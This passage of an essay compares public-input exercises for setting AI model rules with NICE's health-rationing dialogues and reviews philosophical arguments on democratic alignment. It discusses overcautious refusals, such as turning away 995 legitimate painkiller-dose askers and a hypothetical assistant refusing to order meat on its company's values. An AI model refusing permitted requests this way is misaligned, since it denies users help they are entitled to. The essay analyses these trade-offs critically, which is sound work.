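Anthropic (2026) surveyed far more people, 51,993 Americans, and published the results in June. The survey asked about hopes, fears and government policy instead of how a model should answer particular requests, so it provides little evidence about what the rules should be and more about who should write them. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. These answers are awkward for companies that keep the final decision,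 but they don't show that people would rather give it to elected politicians.

Frazier proposes giving the decision to 100 randomly selected Americans. They would serve for two years and start with three months of training. They would then choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train models on one of the three.

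Such a council would have far more time than a citizens' jury and, unlike NICE's Citizens Council, would make a choice with direct consequences. But its members would not draft the constitutions, and experts from government and industry would prepare their training materials. A company could also refuse the contracts, so the plan depends on how much companies want government business.

Google DeepMind researchers have tried to involve more people by having AI agents speak for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people took part in three processes for dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then joined the discussion on their behalf. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

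Most people preferred to take part themselves. On a scale where the single system's average rating is 0 and direct participation's is 100, having an agent scored 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness. Participants also changed their views more when they took part directly, so people who send an agent may miss some of the learning that makes deliberation useful.

Agents could also create new inequalities. In 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, agents told to write more or cooperate less had more influence on the final budget. Agents based on Claude also had more influence than those based on other models. Someone who knew how to instruct an agent, or had access to a better one, could therefore have a larger say. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

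### Five comparisons with health care

NICE's 2025 dialogue on severe disease provides a useful comparison with the two companies' main exercises:

| | NICE, 2025 | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who framed the questions | NICE and its contractor | The organisers, though participants could add statements | OpenAI |
| Whether people saw the cost to others | Yes, in a budget exercise | Only if a statement mentioned it | No |
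| Whether they deliberated | Ten hours of workshops | They voted on each other's statements | They ranked answers alone |
| Who could overrule them | NICE, and ministers on spending | The organisers | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Whether the outcome was explained | NICE published its conclusions | The organisers published the data and their own judgement calls | OpenAI gave reasons for refusals |

Anthropic gave participants more freedom to raise new subjects than NICE did, but both organisations had made many important decisions before they asked anyone. NICE's participants ran into this limit when they wanted to discuss the cost-effectiveness threshold. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the public could have a say at every stage of AI development, including what data to use and whether to build a system at all.

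The greatest difference concerns effects on other people. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, so they could consider erotica, for example, without considering children's safety. Someone who reads one tailored political message may see only a helpful reply. But a rule that permits such messages also permits a campaign to send millions of them. The voters it manipulates are as invisible to the respondent as the patients who lose out when the NHS buys an expensive drug.

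Refusals can also do harm. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, and five of them intend harm. A rule against answering may stop some of the five, but it also turns away the other 995, including parents whose child has just swallowed some tablets. In a person trade-off, respondents could say how many such refusals would be as bad as helping one person do harm, which they can't show by ranking four answers to one user.

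Anthis and colleagues' work suggests that people may agree too easily when a rule appears to involve no trade-offs. When their agents drafted general policy statements, the simulated people were satisfied so easily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers switched the task to dividing a fixed budget to produce real disagreement. Simulated people are weak evidence about real ones, but participants in NICE's dialogue also began to disagree about severity once they had learned about opportunity cost. Anthropic might not have found such broad agreement if its participants had learned about it too.

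If OpenAI's participants had deliberated about the risk of mass persuasion, they might have accepted the ban on tailored political content, or they might have found the company's fears exaggerated. Most health care surveys don't give people a chance to deliberate either, but OpenAI set aside a popular proposal partly because of risks it had not asked participants to consider.

None of the three organisers had promised to follow the public's answers. The two companies were fairly open about what they did with the answers, and Anthropic published examples of the statements it had rejected. That is more than NICE's board did for the Citizens Council. Daniels and Sabin's conditions for a fair process also require a way to challenge the decision, which neither company's exercise provided. OpenAI did not ask participants whether its proposed rules matched what they had meant.

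### Where the comparison weakens

A chatbot can give blunt criticism to one user who wants it and encouragement to another without either losing out, whereas a health service has to share a fixed budget. OpenAI already lets users adjust its models' personality and says it could eventually offer several sets of defaults. A company may therefore not need a collective decision on questions of style. It does need one when a response could hurt someone outside the conversation, and lessons from rationing seem most relevant to those cases.

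Health care allocation rules also cover fewer situations than rules for AI behaviour. Oregon could rank 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, but no developer can list everything that people might ask a chatbot. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs later rulings to settle cases that its drafters did not foresee. The public can approve a principle such as objectivity without knowing how a model will apply it to a question about polygyny in Senegal.

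A model may also fail to apply the principle as its developers intended, whereas software that uses a kidney formula calculates the score as written, even if the formula is unfair. Early versions of both models in Anthropic's experiment responded to "hey" by apologising for harmful answers they had not given, because the training had put too much weight on harmlessness.

It is also unclear which public a company should ask. NICE makes decisions for a health service that people in England pay for and use. Anthropic's 1,002 participants were all American, and OpenAI excluded people who could not read English, but both companies' models have users in many countries. If Senegalese and American respondents disagreed about the polygyny question, a company would have to decide whether its model's answer should depend on who was asking, whom the question concerned or which view was more common.

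Finally, health authorities work under governments and courts that can overrule them. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court told parliament to protect disabled patients in triage, whatever most people thought about it. AI companies also have to obey the law, but within those limits they can write their own rules and decide how much weight to give a poll. A dissatisfied user can switch to another company's model, while a patient waiting for a kidney usually can't switch to another health authority. But switching doesn't help people harmed by someone else's use of a model.

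### Philosophers' doubts about democratic alignment

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, although 90% treated them as measurable. Most of the groups that rated models' answers in these papers had fewer than 100 people.

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine whether the people affected by AI should choose its rules or leave them to experts in ethics. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, and nobody can prove which view is correct. Supporters of a democratic approach hope that a fair procedure can justify rules even though no moral theory can. Huang and colleagues take this position, citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to find principles people widely regard as fair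 rather than the true moral theory.

The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov object that the existing methods, which include collecting moral judgements from crowds, training models on human ratings and training them on written constitutions, are not democratic. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are ways to put values into a model, and that either experts or the public could choose the values. The distinction is useful, but Anthropic's project shows that choosing the values and training the model can affect each other. Its organisers removed some statements because the training method could not use them, and limited the number of ideas partly to make the training more likely to work.

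Another argument for democracy is that large groups can be wiser than individuals. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority will almost always be wrong. Voters also influence one another, so their judgments are not fully independent. Experts could use the same theorem to defend a vote among themselves. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which people who support democracy because of moral uncertainty may not want to assume.

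Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for public control concerns coercion. Suppose a company decides that buying meat is wrong, so its AI assistant refuses to order any. The company has imposed its values on customers who disagree, and letting them help write the rules might make that legitimate. But customers who can easily use another assistant, or go to a shop, are not really being coerced, any more than shoppers at a vegan supermarket are. On this view, keeping several differently aligned models available could protect people's freedom even if experts wrote all the rules. The argument for public control is stronger when a model is harder to avoid.

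Even where coercion is real, a vote may not justify it. Someone has to decide who can vote, how to count the votes and whether to hold a discussion first, and people can reasonably disagree about those choices too. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could decide how much weight to give each group's preferences, but someone would have to design the council. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that deeply divided people will agree only on principles too weak to regulate a model. Anthropic's rejected statements about liberty and the common good are an example. If developers fill such gaps themselves, they again impose their own values.

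Experts who are unsure which moral view is correct could weight each view by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that refusing a request would be slightly wrong, which they score as 1, and a 30% chance that fulfilling it would be seriously wrong, which they score as 10. The expected wrongness is 0.7 for refusing and 3 for fulfilling, so the model should refuse. This makes the reasoning explicit, but the public could fairly ask where the experts got their numbers.

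Steingrüber and Baum conclude that relying only on experts or only on the public may not be enough. In one arrangement they describe, the public says which considerations matter, and experts add any that the public missed or veto some of them. OpenAI's study worked somewhat like this, but the experts with the veto worked for OpenAI, whose product the rules would govern.
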